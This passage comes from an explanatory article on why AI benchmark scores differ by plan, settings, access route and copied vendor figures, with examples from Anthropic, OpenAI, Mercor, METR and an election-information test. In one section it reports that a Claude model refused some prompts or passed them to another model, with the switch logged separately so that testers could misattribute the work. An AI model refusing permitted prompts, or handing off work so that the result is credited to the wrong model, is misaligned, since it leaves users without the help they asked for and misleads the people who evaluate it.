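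More customers can get close to this result than to the cybersecurity scores. GPT-6.2 Astra was available from the first day in Work and Codex on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). API customers pay $8 and $40 per million tokens, so 100 tasks like those in the test would cost them about $450. For requests above 272,000 input tokens, the prices rise to $16 and $60, according to 极客公园.

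### Anthropic's two names for one model

Anthropic sells one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that pass a verification programme. A reader therefore has to check which version a score belongs to, and the column heading isn't always enough. In OpenAI's September table, some of the numbers under "Claude Fable" come from Mythos.

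The difference can be several points. R&D World (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scored 84.3, and attributes the gap to Fable's switches to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9 percent of Fable's attempts switched partway through. If the other attempts did as well as Mythos, those that switched scored about 18 points lower on average (3.7 ÷ 0.209).

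That is a surprisingly big loss, since Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent on the whole benchmark by itself. Taking over a half-finished task may be harder than starting it, or the interrupted tasks may have been the hardest ones for Opus. Either way, 84.3 is the better guide for an ordinary customer because it includes the switches. A firm whose work rarely involves security could expect a score closer to 88.0.

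Anthropic's other settings in June were maximum effort and an average over five attempts. Averaging suits most readers because it estimates what a customer gets from one attempt. But Digital Applied also reports that Anthropic copied its rivals' scores from the rivals' own documents. OpenAI's table also mixes scores produced in different ways. OpenAI ran its own test of Claude on a health benchmark, while some other Claude scores reflect changes that Anthropic made to the tests.

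Copying scores can even reverse a ranking. These are the two companies' figures for Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test in which a model carries out a scientific investigation. Vellum, another company blog, reproduces Anthropic's figures.

| Model | Anthropic's table (%) | OpenAI's table (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4 | 22.4 |

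Fable 5 leads Sol in Anthropic's table but trails it in OpenAI's. Neither lead shows which model is better, because each model's score has a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is at least 5 points.

### A consumer benchmark that used the API

A benchmark can cover consumer tasks without testing a consumer product. Mercor's *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) has 400 hidden tasks in shopping, food, gaming and home repairs. In one published example, the task is to find two laptops that can run a particular game for under 800 Canadian dollars. Mercor collected the answers through the model companies' APIs in late November 2025, with web search on and thinking set to high or the maximum budget wherever the model allowed it. It ran every task eight times and averaged the scores.

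GPT-5 came first with 56.1 percent, followed by o3 Pro with 55.2 and GPT-5.1 with 55.1. The 95 percent interval for GPT-5 runs from 52.8 to 59.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain. On the 80 tasks that Mercor published, GPT-5.1 came first and GPT-5 third.

Any developer could request GPT-5 at high effort. It is less clear whether consumers could get the same setting, because *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* doesn't match its settings to subscription plans. ChatGPT Plus subscribers who had switched from the default, Standard, to Extended thinking may have come close. Most people weren't subscribers, though, and the paper cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that 97 percent of consumers use only free AI products.

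The prompts were also more detailed than most people's. The experts first wrote very simple requests, and the models routinely left out things the experts expected, such as prices and links. Mercor then added a sentence to most prompts asking for these details, and most tasks included a description of the user. These additions make the grading fairer to the models, but somebody who types "find my brother a cheap gaming laptop" will probably get a worse answer than the score suggests.

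GPT-5's score of 56 percent doesn't mean that it completed 56 percent of the tasks. An answer that misses the main point of the request gets zero. In shopping and gaming, an answer loses a point for each claim that the web sources don't support. If an answer to a five-part shopping request has three supported claims, one unsupported claim and one omission, it scores (3 − 1) ÷ 5, or 40 percent, though it appears to meet four of the five requirements.

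The eight scores for the same task had an average standard deviation of 16.4 points, so even a consumer with the same settings might have had a very different experience on any one question. The overall score is best read as an estimate of what a developer would get when building a shopping or cooking assistant with plenty of reasoning and careful prompts. It is probably too high for a free user, though nobody has measured by how much.

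### Independent tests have conditions too

Independent testers often choose the most powerful settings because they want to know what a model can do. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first on the company's Intelligence Index, with 65 points at maximum effort and with the default fallback on. Each task cost $26.54 on average and took 44 minutes of model time. Running 100 such tasks one after another would cost a developer $2,654 and take about three days. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the same index for about $4 per task, and many firms would reasonably accept the lower score at that price.

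Fallbacks also cause problems for outside testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when they tried Fable 5 in the summer, it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so a tester who saved only the answers could have credited Fable with Opus's work. Some testers didn't give Fable their private questions at all, because Anthropic required all users to let it store prompts for 30 days.

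METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set a good example of disclosure when it summarized its test of Claude Mythos 5.2. It had API access to an early version of the model and recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Readers can tell from these details that the test provides little information about a Claude subscription and that Anthropic had some influence over the wording.

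### The election test

In autumn 2026, testers and vendors disagreed about the access route used in a test of seven chatbots. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported on the test, which was done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October, 14 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

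Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

Both statements could be true. Anthropic said that safeguards "may" have been off, but it did not say they would have prevented the errors. "Comparable" is also vague. With 50 questions on each route and an error rate near one in three, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points, so the web version could have been much better without the testers noticing.

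The most useful evidence would be the nonprofit's results for each question, with the route (website or API), date, model and search setting. If Claude gave the same wrong deadline on the website and through the API, the safeguards missing from the API didn't cause that error. If the website sent voters to an official election site while the API invented a date, Anthropic has a good case that the API results don't represent the website. Anthropic could help by naming the safeguards and saying where they were active.

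A new test could put each question to both routes within minutes of each other, several times, and have graders check the answers against official information without knowing which route produced them. If the routes disagreed on 20 percent of questions, about 160 questions would be enough to detect a 10-point difference. But the saved October answers matter more, because voting rules, deadlines and the products all change, and a new test would only describe Claude on the day it was run.

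The website results are the relevant ones for a voter who used the Claude app. A high error rate on the API is a warning for a newspaper that built an election assistant on it, even if Anthropic is right, because the newspaper would have to supply the missing safeguards itself.

### Which way the errors go

The table shows how common testing choices are likely to mislead three kinds of reader. "Too high" means the published score is higher than that reader should expect.

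| Testing choice | Typical consumer | Managed seat holder | API developer | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top subscription tier | Too high | Often too high, depending on the seat and administrator | Either way | Vendors document the differences between plans, but hardly anyone has measured their effect on scores |
| Default settings | About right on the day of the test | Either way, because administrators can change defaults | Often too low for a developer who tunes the settings | Good evidence that defaults change; the effect ranges from nothing to over 20 points |
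| Single run | No consistent direction | No consistent direction | No consistent direction | Strong, from repeated runs |
| Human help | Too high if the agent works unattended | Too high, unless colleagues or existing logins provide the same help | Too high, unless the system provides the same help | Direction clear; the largest figures come from companies that sell such help |
| Time limit | Too low for patient customers, too high for hurried ones | Same | Too low for overnight jobs | Strong where many runs time out, otherwise a small effect |
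| Copied vendor score | Usually too high | Usually too high | Too high without the vendor's effort level and harness | Fair; vendors disclose favourable settings, but few tests compare them with ordinary ones |

These errors can't simply be added together. A score from a test on the top tier with default settings may be too high for a free user and too low for a developer, and either error could go unnoticed in a single run. Differences between harnesses, and changes in rank between the API and chat, can also matter more than anything in the table.

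OpenAI reports that ChatGPT Agent scored 68.9 percent on BrowseComp. When Toloka tested the agent by hand on the ChatGPT website, 40.4 percent of the results were rated Good.

The last row of the table applies to OpenAI's score, so that score is probably higher than a consumer would get on default settings. At most, it shows that ChatGPT Agent, in a configuration OpenAI chose, could answer about 69 percent of BrowseComp's questions at the time. A developer can't assume the underlying model would do as well in another harness, and a company can't infer from the score how well the product would write a sales report.

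Toloka's score comes from a single run on the top tier with default settings. It suggests that a subscriber to that plan in autumn 2025, with a well-written brief, could expect a finished result on roughly 40 percent of tasks like Toloka's. The range is about 31 to 50 percent, counting only the uncertainty from the number of tasks. Someone on a cheaper plan should probably expect less. An employee with a managed seat could use the result as a rough starting point if the workspace had similar settings, but a developer can learn very little from it.

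The scores of 68.9 and 40.4 come from tests with different tasks and grading, so the 28.5-point difference doesn't show how much using the website lowers the score.

### What a report has to include

A reader can make this kind of judgement only if the testers write down what they did. A usable report gives these details for every system, including the rivals:

- the product, its mode and the access route, with the harness if the testers used the API
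- the plan, the type of account, the country and the dates
- the model name, the effort level, and every refusal or fallback
- the administrator's settings for a managed seat, or the model version and system prompt for the API
- the tools and connected apps, and whether memory was on
- the full prompts, including any text the testers added
- the number of attempts, the rule for reruns, and whether the score is a first attempt, an average or the best result
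- every human intervention and the reason for it
- what started and stopped the clock, the time limit, and how the testers scored timeouts
- the scoring formula, who graded the work, and whether the graders knew which system had produced it
- the source, date and settings of every score the testers copied
- who paid for the test, and whether a vendor could edit the report
- the result and saved output for each task
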